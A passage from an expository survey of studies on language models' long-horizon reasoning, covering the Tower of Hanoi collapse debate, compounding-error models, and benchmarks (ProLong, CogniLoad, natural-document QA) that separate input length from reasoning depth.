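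The moves in the Tower of Hanoi don't have to be worked out in order. For move 12, halving 12 until the result is odd takes two halvings and gives 3. Two halvings mean that the third-smallest disk moves, and because 3 is the second odd number, this is that disk's second move. Each disk always travels around the pegs in the same direction, so this also determines which two pegs it moves between. The number of moves, 2^N − 1, therefore measures output length. It equals the number of solving steps only if the solver works out each move from the position left by the previous one.

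Shojaee and colleagues also found that the number of moves predicted difficulty poorly across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk tower but failed on an 11-move river crossing. They argue that the river crossing has far fewer possibilities to search, and suggest that the models had seen few large river crossings in training. They may be right, but the size of the search space matters little in the Tower of Hanoi if the model already knows the rule. The two puzzles differ in both familiarity and the need for search, so comparing them cannot show which caused the failure.

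### The supplied algorithms

The test with an algorithm in the prompt was meant to remove planning and leave only execution, but it did not do this for checker jumping. The supplied pseudocode tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search and keep track of every abandoned branch. The lack of improvement on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence about execution.

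For the Tower of Hanoi, the pseudocode determines every move. The lack of improvement could mean that the models cannot follow a procedure reliably, or that they already knew this one. In both cases the problem is in executing a plan, not finding one. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as reasoning, since Shojaee and colleagues include the reliable execution of logical steps and their critics mostly don't.

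### Unsolvable river crossings

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river crossings had no solution. In this puzzle, N actors and their N agents cross in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a solution exists if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and the models got no credit whatever they answered.

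The objection is correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on the larger puzzles, because most models already failed with three pairs. Their reply is also correct, since three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two.

### Token limits and early stopping

Long answers can also exceed the output limit. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the Claude and DeepSeek models could not have listed all the moves for 13 disks within their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than 12 disks.

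The limit cannot explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 or 5,100 tokens. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen put the maximum at six or seven disks, assuming that models rewrite the complete list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected the estimate after readers objected that models don't do this.

Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early because the answer would be long. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping could also explain the drop in thinking tokens. However, it would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have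 excluded some abbreviated ones, but early stopping is unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse.

### A program for 15 disks

Lawsen then asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote the program in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen describes as very high accuracy. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for strong statistical conclusions.

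Even if a larger test confirmed the result, it would establish less than Lawsen claims. The recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled it. The program is also the same length for any number of disks, so writing it for 15 disks is no harder than writing it for three. Success is good evidence that the models had a correct general method available, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves, as the original test required.

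Shojaee and colleagues reply to the related suggestion that models should have been allowed to use tools such as a programming environment. They compare this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure execution, but it does not settle what the failure shows about planning.

### Small errors over many moves

A model that knows the method can still fail if it makes an occasional mistake. Let s be its per-step accuracy and H the number of moves. If s is the same for every move and errors are independent and never corrected, the probability of getting every move right is s multiplied by itself H times:

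success = s^H, so s = success^(1/H)

The accuracy needed for 90% success is therefore 0.9^(1/H):

| Disks | Moves | Per-step accuracy for 90% success | One error allowed in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.9996 | 2,400 moves |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.9999 | 9,700 moves |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.999997 | 311,000 moves |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.9999999 | 10 million moves |

Each added disk roughly squares the probability of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with eight disks would succeed 81% of the time with nine, 66% with ten, 43% with 11, 19% with 12 and 3% with 13. The success rate appears to collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model is equally accurate on every move.

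DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% with eight disks corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that accuracy, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk towers, or less than one in 25 attempts. The formula therefore predicts the drop to near zero even if the model loses no ability between eight and nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues have two arguments against explanations of this kind. One is that errors come early, often within the first 10% or 20% of the solution. This rules out the token limit as the cause, but compounding errors could also produce early errors. With 99% accuracy per move, the first error comes after about 100 moves on average, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 4,095.

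Their other argument comes from running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always writes its most likely next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks. But this setting removes only random choice, and the most likely token can still be wrong. There is also just one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle of each size, so at temperature zero every attempt should give the same answer, and each size amounts to a single trial.

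Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. This is a better argument against a constant error rate, under which the first error should come at about the same point in both. Unless the difference was due to chance, something other than the number of moves must have changed.

### When errors are not independent

The formula s^H can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates the success rate of a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, or one whose errors are concentrated in a few bad runs. Suppose half the runs have a per-step accuracy of 0.9999 and the other half 0.98, perhaps because the second half started with the wrong plan. Using the average accuracy of about 0.99, the formula gives almost no chance of completing 1,023 moves, but about 45% of runs would succeed, nearly all of them from the first half.

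Accuracy can also get worse during a run. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that s^H fits badly on long, repetitive tasks. They propose that small errors in attention build up across the context, and that the model writes a wrong token once their combined size passes a threshold. For a task of length c, their formula is:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

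Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of different ways for the output to go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The two formulas make very different predictions, even when we set both to give 90% with eight disks:

| Disks | Independent errors | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 90% |
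| 9 | 81% | 44% |
| 10 | 66% | 13% |
| 11 | 43% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 18% | 0.9% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy collapses even more abruptly, again without any change in the model's method. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results closely, but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. In their Tower of Hanoi test, they kept the number of disks at ten and varied only how many moves the model had to write, which separates output length from the size of the puzzle. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since other processes could produce similar curves with two adjustable numbers.

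### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes planning from the task. Each model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn, the model is given one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge required, the model only has to execute.

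With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the constant accuracy assumed in s^H.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so the longer context was not the only problem. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse after a faulty one. The Qwen3 models didn't show the effect with thinking enabled, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring back to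 earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, close to the rate needed for 90% success on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. But the steps in the two tasks differ, and a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so 2,176 words do not require 2,176 dependent operations. The plan also gets longer with the task, so input length and the number of steps rise together. The experiment is strong evidence that models can fail even when they don't need to plan, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from length.

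### One move at a time

In the original test, a model had to choose each move and also keep track of every disk. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to track the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. If losing track of the disks had been the main problem, the models should have solved larger towers.

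Models did worse when they played move by move, and collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues suggest that a model can reproduce a memorized solution when it writes the whole list, but not when it plays move by move. The evidence is limited, because they ran each test only once, on up to eight disks, and did not test reasoning models in the move-by-move version.

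Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move at a time, but got the opposite result. Their system solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call gave the model a strategy for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call.

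The system also corrected errors by voting. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With one error in 1,000 votes and no voting, the model would make about 1,050 mistakes over the whole tower. A lead of two reduces the expected number to about one, and a lead of three to about 0.001.

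Voting works only if different attempts at the same move don't tend to fail together. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves were much more error-prone than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They therefore discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, which were more often wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

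The experiments differ in what the model had to provide for itself:

| Experiment | Method for choosing moves | Position of the disks | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, main test | Model | Model | All the moves |
| Shojaee and colleagues, algorithm in prompt | Supplied | Model | All the moves |
| Lawsen | Model | Not needed | A program |
| Su and colleagues | Model | Supplied | One move, with the full history in view |
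| Meyerson and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied | One move, without the history |

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, which is good evidence that a move in a large tower is no harder than one in a small tower when the model is given the method and the current position. The result doesn't show whether the model could have found the method or kept track of a million moves by itself. The prompts were short and similar, which kept the task within the range the model was familiar with, as summaries did for a small transformer that finished very long Sudoku searches.

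It is less clear why the models failed in Su and colleagues' move-by-move test. The test gave them no method, but it also showed them all their earlier moves, including any loops, and self-conditioning could have made those loops harder to escape. An experimenter could separate these two possible causes by running one test that supplies the method and keeps the move history, and another that withholds the method and removes the history, without voting in either.

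### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on nine puzzles. All the models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth level, GPT-5 Pro and every other model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 showed what Utsho and colleagues call a collapse.

They score a response as a collapse if the model gives no complete, readable answer within its token budget, and as an ordinary failure if a full answer contains an illegal move. The budget stayed the same as the puzzles grew. The fourth-level result may therefore reflect the length of the answer more than difficulty in choosing moves.

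GPT-5 Pro's results on another puzzle fit this explanation. It solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the other models failed from the third level onward. These problems can require a lot of search, but their answers are short. The levels of different puzzles are not strictly comparable, so this is suggestive evidence at most. Still, if both puzzles measure a single ability to reason, it is hard to explain why a model would handle the harder search but fail on the longer answer.

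## Prolog proofs and logic puzzles that vary length and difficulty separately

In the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle's description stays short while the answer grows. Logic problems can instead have a one-digit answer and an input that grows with the proof. For *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, ProLong, and tested recent reasoning models on it. Their first analysis could not separate length from difficulty, so they designed a second experiment that could.

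Prolog is a programming language based on logic. A program consists of facts and rules, and the user asks whether a statement follows from them. This small program is modelled on an example by Al-Negheimish and colleagues:

```
f(X,Y) :- g(Y,X), h(X).
g(X,Y) :- k(X), m(Y).
m(X) :- n(X).
n(X) :- w(X).
h(ann).  k(ben).  w(ann).
?- f(ann,ben).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", capital letters are variables, and ann and ben are objects. The first rule means that f holds for X and Y if g holds for Y and X, in that order, and h holds for X. The last line is the query.

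To prove f(ann,ben), we need g(ben,ann) and h(ann). The program lists h(ann) as a fact. Proving g(ben,ann) requires k(ben), which is also a fact, and m(ann). Proving m(ann) requires n(ann), which in turn requires the fact w(ann). The longest chain passes through four rules, so the proof has depth 4.

### How the generator builds a proof

The generator starts from the query and works towards the facts:

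1. Write a rule whose left side is the query. Draw the number of conditions on its right side at random.
2. If the query has depth N, give at least one condition depth N − 1 and each of the others a random depth from 0 to N − 1.
3. Do the same for every condition, using a new predicate (a name such as f or g) each time. A condition of depth 0 becomes a fact.
4. Copy the facts for a second set of objects, and change one of them so that the query fails for those objects.
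5. Shuffle the rules and facts.

Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query. Every predicate has at most one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack. The standard interpreter SWI-Prolog takes about half a second on the largest programs.

ProLong has 200 questions at each even depth from 0 to 22, or 2,400 in total. The median input grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

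Depth counts the steps in a proof's longest chain and greatly understates the total work. Rules have a little over two conditions on average, so the proof has many branches, and the query is provable only if every branch ends in a fact. The median program has about 230 predicates at depth 10 and 5,600 at depth 22. The longest chain roughly doubles between these depths, while the number of predicates to establish and the number of tokens both grow about 24-fold.

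### Eight models on deeper proofs

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were nearly perfect on shallow proofs, but beyond depth 10 most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 and falling to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. Even the longest inputs filled only a fraction of the models' context windows.

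As proofs got deeper, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, claiming that the program lacked support it in fact contained. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that such models are in effect giving up.

The structure of the proofs is another possible explanation. Every branch must succeed for a query to be proved, so overlooking a single fact makes a provable query seem unprovable. If a model overlooked one predicate in a thousand, it would still complete about 80% of proofs with 230 predicates but fewer than 1% of those with 5,600. It would also get most unprovable queries right, though often for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries fit this account. The model correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22 but named the correct missing fact for only 34 of them.

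The two Qwen3.5 models failed differently, often using up their output limit of about 82,000 tokens before giving an answer. This happened even at depth 10, where the median input has only about 2,500 tokens.

### Why the first regression could not separate length from depth

To find out whether length or depth caused the decline, Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of being right:

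log odds = a + b × length + c × depth

Here length is the logarithm of the number of tokens, and a differs between models. Both predictors are measured in standard deviations, so b is the change in log odds when length rises by one standard deviation and depth stays the same.

For the four open-weight models retested later, b was −1.48 and c was −0.15, and c did not differ significantly from zero. Length and depth were so closely correlated (r = 0.97) that the data contained very little information about the separate effect of each, so these estimates are only weak evidence that length explained almost everything and depth almost nothing.

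When a typical program gets both deeper and longer by one standard deviation, the fitted log odds fall by 1.48 + 0.15 = 1.63. They would fall by about the same amount if both coefficients were about −0.8. The data determine the sum of the coefficients well, but these two very different splits predict almost the same accuracy for most programs.

Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − r²) when there are two predictors. For r = 0.97, it is about 17. Each coefficient's variance is therefore about 17 times what it would be if length and depth were uncorrelated, and its standard error is about four times as large. The factor is exact for ordinary linear regression and a good approximation for logistic regression. An experimenter would need about 17 times as many questions to make up for the correlation.

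Estimation noise probably explains only part of the lopsided split, though Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute the split to it. The reported p-value for depth, 0.108, implies a standard error of about 0.09, which is too small to move the estimate from −0.8 to −0.15. The true error is larger because the regression treats answers about the same program as independent, but it would have to be several times larger to explain that difference.

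The regression has a second problem, which more questions would not fix. It can separate length from depth only by comparing programs that are unusually long or short for their depth. In ProLong, a program is unusually long for its depth because its rules have more conditions or its side branches go deeper, so its proof also contains more predicates. The length coefficient therefore includes the effect of a larger proof.

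### Several questions about one program

The solution was to keep the input the same while varying the proof depth, which is possible because any program with a deep proof also contains shallower ones. In the example above, the same seven rules and facts support questions at depth 4 about f(ann,ben), depth 3 about g(ben,ann), depth 2 about m(ann) and depth 1 about n(ann).

Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10. For each program, they used one provable and one unprovable query at each of depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and gave the 600 questions to the four open models. The correlation between length and depth was now 0.0003, so the variance inflation factor was 1. The coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, and both differed significantly from zero.

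The estimated negative effect of each extra level of depth is about five times as large in this result as in the first regression. The gap between −0.36 and −0.15 looks smaller because both coefficients are per standard deviation of depth, which is about 6.9 levels in the original questions, which go up to 22, but only 3.4 levels in the new ones.

The coefficient for length is less reliable than the one for depth. Every program now supplies questions at all six depths, so the effect of depth comes from comparisons within a program, while the effect of length still comes from comparing 50 programs that happened to differ in size. Each program contributed 48 answers, which the regression again treated as independent, so the p-value for length is probably too small. One unit of length is the spread of sizes among 50 similar programs, and one unit of depth is 3.4 levels, so the similar size of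 the coefficients does not mean that length and depth are equally important in general.

### What length and depth each cost

We can estimate the two costs more directly by comparing the average accuracy of the four models in both experiments:

| Depth | Original input (median tokens) | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shared program of about 2,604 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
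| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Accuracy is 99.1% on depth-0 questions about a short program. It drops about 14 percentage points, to 85.5%, when the same kind of question is asked about a program of about 2,604 tokens. Raising the depth to 10 without changing the program lowers it about 17 more points, to 68.3%. The bottom row serves as a check because both experiments use nearly the same kind of problem there, and their results differ by 1.5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

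By this count, depth lowers accuracy slightly more than length does. In log odds, however, the drop is about 3.0 for length and about 1.0 for depth. The error rate also rises by a larger factor with length, from 0.9% to 14.5%, than with depth, from 14.5% to 31.7%. Both factors lower accuracy whichever scale is used, but because both scales are valid, a claim that one factor matters more than the other has to specify the scale.

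Unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause of the 14-point drop, because all four models accept at least 256,000 tokens. Distraction is much more likely. A depth-0 question needs only one fact, but the shared program has about 95 rules and 268 facts. Almost all of the added text is unused, and it looks just like the text the model needs. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a longer input and similar distractors. To separate the two, an experimenter could pad a short program to the same length with easily ignored text, such as comments.

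The 17-point drop from depth also mixes two effects, because deeper questions have longer proofs but fewer distractors. At depth 10, the proof uses every rule and about half of the facts. If distractors hurt performance, 17 points underestimates the effect of the longer proof. But the longer proof also has about 230 predicates instead of one, so its effect reflects much more work as well as a longer chain.

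A fourth experimental condition would help with both problems. A proof of depth 10 needs just ten rules if each rule has only one condition, about as many as a typical program of depth 4. ProLong's generator rarely if ever produces these short, deep programs. Adding them would show how much a long chain reduces performance when the input is short and the proof has no side branches. It would also show whether length reduces performance more on deep proofs than on shallow ones, which three experimental conditions are not enough to determine.

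Guessing and unfinished answers also make the percentages harder to interpret. Guessing gets 50%, so accuracy can fall only about 49 points from its starting value before it reaches chance, and length and depth together account for 31 of those points. But an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so a model that often fails to finish can score below chance. Two of the four models in the shared-program experiment were the Qwen3.5 models that had this problem in the original experiment, so part of the drop in accuracy attributed to depth may come from long reasoning.

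The experiment also did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it stopped at depth 10, before either started to fail. It shows that length and depth both hurt four open models on moderately deep proofs, but it does not explain why the best models collapse at depth 16 or 20.

### CogniLoad's three settings

A generator can also avoid the correlation from the start by setting each factor independently. In CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues describe several people and then list statements that change their attributes. Suppose Brent has green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. The first statement makes everyone with green socks listen to electronic music. The second gives yellow gloves to everyone who has purple gloves and last listened to classical music.

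Brent meets the first statement's condition, so he switches to electronic music. The second statement then no longer applies, and he keeps the purple gloves. If the statements were applied in the opposite order, his gloves would have become yellow. A solver therefore has to apply the statements in order, and the final question asks for one attribute of one person.

The generator has three settings:

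- **The number of statements, N**, is 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- **The difficulty, d**, is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. It controls the number of people, the number of attributes and how complicated each statement can be.
- **The share of relevant statements, ρ**, has seven values from 5% to 95%. A statement is relevant if it changes the person in the question. The rest are distractors that change only other people.

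Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models from 2025 on all 140 combinations, with 100 puzzles per combination for most open models and 10 for the more expensive ones. Because every value of one setting occurs equally often with every value of the others, the settings are uncorrelated. The table gives accuracy for some of the models, averaged over the other two settings:

| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | d = 1 | d = 10 |
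|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 95% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 88% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 76% | 28% |

Kaiser and colleagues conclude that length is the dominant factor, which is true of the strongest models over the ranges tested. By their regression coefficients, going from 20 to 250 statements lowers the log odds more than going from d = 1 to d = 10 in 13 of the 22 models, including GPT-5 and o3. Difficulty has the larger effect in the other nine, which include most of the weakest. Testing a wider or narrower range of either setting could also change which effect is larger, since there is no common scale for comparing ten levels of d with a 12.5-fold increase in N.

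Some of the apparent effect of length comes from the token limit, which was about 32,000 for the puzzle and the model's reasoning together. With 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of tokens on 268 of 350 puzzles. It solved 88% of those it finished, compared with 84% for GPT-5, which ran out only 32 times. The puzzles Gemini finished were probably easier than average, but its overall score of 21% mainly reflects how long its reasoning was. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as low but ran out of tokens only 16 times, so most of its errors came from losing track of the puzzle.

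In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting completion and correctness separately. Across all puzzle lengths, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 77% of the CogniLoad puzzles and solved 97% of those, while GPT-5 finished 98% and solved 95% of those.

### Couplings that remain in the generator

Length and the share of relevant statements can be set independently, but adding statements at a fixed share also increases the amount of reasoning. The number of relevant statements is N × ρ, where N is the total number of statements and ρ is the share that are relevant. At a share of 50%, going from 20 to 250 statements raises the number of relevant ones from 10 to 125.

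Raising the difficulty setting, d, also makes a puzzle longer. Each statement has between 1 and d conditions and between 1 and d changes, or d + 1 clauses on average, which is 2 at d = 1 and 11 at d = 10. The opening description also grows, from 2 attribute values to 100. A puzzle with 20 statements at d = 10 counts as short but has about 320 clauses and initial values, so its text is probably longer than that of a puzzle with 100 statements at d = 1, which has about 200.

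To study length without changing the number of relevant updates, we can compare puzzles in which N × ρ is the same. Ten updates are relevant when N is 20 and ρ is 50%, and also when N is 100 and ρ is 10%. Kaiser and colleagues do not tabulate accuracy for these combinations, but their regression coefficients give estimates. The table assumes d = 5:

| Statements | Relevant | Distractors | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
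|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | over 99% | 98% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 99% | 69% | 49% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 96% | 54% | 34% |

Adding 80 distractors to the puzzle (first row to second) lowers the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B by about 29 points. Making 40 of the distractors relevant (second row to third) lowers them by about 15 more. The longer list therefore reduced these two models' estimates more than the additional updates did. GPT-5's estimates are too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

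These are predictions from a smooth formula that assumes ρ has the same effect at every length. The measured curves do not quite fit that assumption, because the effect of ρ weakens as puzzles get longer. The individual results are public, so other researchers could check the estimates by counting correct answers in the matching puzzles.

### Distractors that still require work

Even at an equal number of relevant updates, the longer puzzle takes more work. A distractor doesn't name the people it affects, so a solver has to check its conditions to find out that it doesn't apply. Kaiser and colleagues measure the minimum work of a solver that tracks only the person in the question:

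W = (conditions in all statements) + (changes in relevant statements)

At d = 5, a statement has three conditions and three changes on average. The puzzle in the first row needs 60 + 30 = 90 operations, the one in the second row needs 300 + 30 = 330, and the one in the third needs 300 + 150 = 450. The first two have the same number of relevant updates, but the second needs about 3.7 times as many operations.

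The extra work might be enough to explain Qwen3-32B's decline. If its error rate per operation stayed constant, its accuracy would fall from 78% to about 41%, which is below the estimated 49%. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy would fall only from 98% to 93%, far above the estimated 69%. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have made more errors per operation in the longer puzzle. Possible reasons include attention dilution and confusion between similar statements.

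Distractors that name their target, such as "Anthony puts on yellow gloves", would help to separate these explanations. The solver could dismiss them without checking any conditions, so they would lengthen the input but add hardly any work.

Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better when the share was higher or lower. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff in which a higher share means fewer distractors to filter out but more updates to follow. When 95% of the statements are relevant, a solver can also take a shortcut by ignoring all the conditions, finding the last statement that changes the attribute in the question, and answering with its new value. By the generator's rules, this answer is right about 95% of the time.

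The models do not seem to have used the shortcut much, since even GPT-5 averaged only about 91% at that setting, but a model trained on these puzzles might well learn it. Studies that use CogniLoad to test generalization from easy puzzles to hard ones should therefore leave out the highest values of ρ or check for the shortcut separately.

Kaiser and colleagues report that in 17 of the 22 models, accuracy on puzzles that were both long and complex fell by more than the separate effects of length and complexity would predict. They found no such interaction in GPT-5 or o3 and suggest that these models handle the two almost separately. The evidence for this is limited, because GPT-5 attempted only 1,400 puzzles and got 105 wrong, and a moderate interaction would be hard to detect with so few errors.

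### Statistical control on natural documents

Researchers who study natural documents cannot set length and depth for each question, but they can collect a set of questions in which the two are unrelated. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, novels and scientific articles, using documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

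Each question is labelled with three properties besides length. Evidence scope is the share of the document that contains the supporting evidence. Evidence dispersion is how widely that evidence is spread. Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. For example, to decide which of two films came out first, a reader looks up two dates and then compares them. The lookups do not depend on each other, so the depth is 2.

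The correlation between length and depth was −0.01, so the instability of the first ProLong regression does not arise here. Qin and colleagues tested four models and estimated how much the average score changes when one property goes from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source while the others stay the same:

| Property | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 points |
| Context length | −1.7 points |
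| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 points |

Length and depth again have effects of similar size, but both are about a tenth as large as in the shared-program experiment. One reason is that the figures average over all 17 sources, and eight of them have identical 25th and 75th percentiles of depth, so those sources count as zero. In the other nine, the estimated effects are −3.0 points for depth and −2.1 points for length.

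How Qin and colleagues selected questions probably also reduced the effect of depth. When a source did not supply its own evidence, they kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly all three times from the extracted evidence alone. This removes questions with faulty evidence, but also questions whose reasoning is too hard for that model even without a long document. The remaining questions are better for measuring the difficulty of finding evidence than the difficulty of reasoning from it.

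Noise in the labels would have a similar effect, because random errors in a predictor usually make its effect look smaller than it is. Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, estimated the depth of every question. They agreed exactly on 65.6% of questions, and the rank correlation between their estimates was only 0.48. ProLong and CogniLoad don't have this problem, because the exact depth or number of updates is known from the generation process.

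On the natural questions, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered scores by about 2.0 points when the evidence was widely spread and 1.1 points when it was close together. Extra text therefore seems to distract a model more when it separates the pieces of evidence the model has to combine. It remained unclear whether length also does more harm on deeper questions, since the estimated difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

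Regression can adjust only for properties that researchers have measured. A deeper question may also have vaguer wording or require more arithmetic, and either could lower the score. Among questions with widely spread evidence, scores were 6.7 points lower on the deepest questions than on the shallowest. The gap shrank to 0.8 points when Qin and colleagues left out SciTrek, a source that asks for counts and comparisons across scientific articles. The larger gap may therefore reflect something particular to SciTrek's questions.

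Qin and colleagues propose testing the causes directly by changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. Their HotpotQA questions would suit this well because each long document consists of short Wikipedia passages followed by full articles. An experimenter could ask the same question with none, some or all of the full articles attached.

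## Reinforcement learning on easy problems in a grid of depth and complexity

The Prolog and logic-puzzle benchmarks test finished models, but measuring easy-to-hard generalization also requires control over the training problems. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gained that control by training a 107-million-parameter language model from scratch on generated stories. They first trained it on easy stories, then used reinforcement learning on chosen levels of difficulty. In this second phase, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

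### The story generator

Each story follows objects as they change hands or break. Here is a short one in the same style:

*Alice owns the red ball. Carla owns the blue cup. Alice lends the red ball to Bob. Carla breaks the blue cup. Bob returns the red ball to Alice. Alice gives the red ball to Dave.*

The generator keeps track of who owns each object, who has it and whether it is broken. It also mixes in facts about family relations. Each story can supply four kinds of problem:

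- **Deductive:** Who has the red ball at the end? (Dave.)
- **Abductive:** The generator removes an event or a starting fact, and the model has to recover it. Without the fifth sentence, Bob has the ball after the loan but Alice has it before the gift, so Bob must have returned it.
- **Inductive:** The model infers a family rule from two or three examples, such as "a father's sister is an aunt", and applies it to new people.
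- **Analogy:** The model completes "A is to B as C is to ?" using a family relation.

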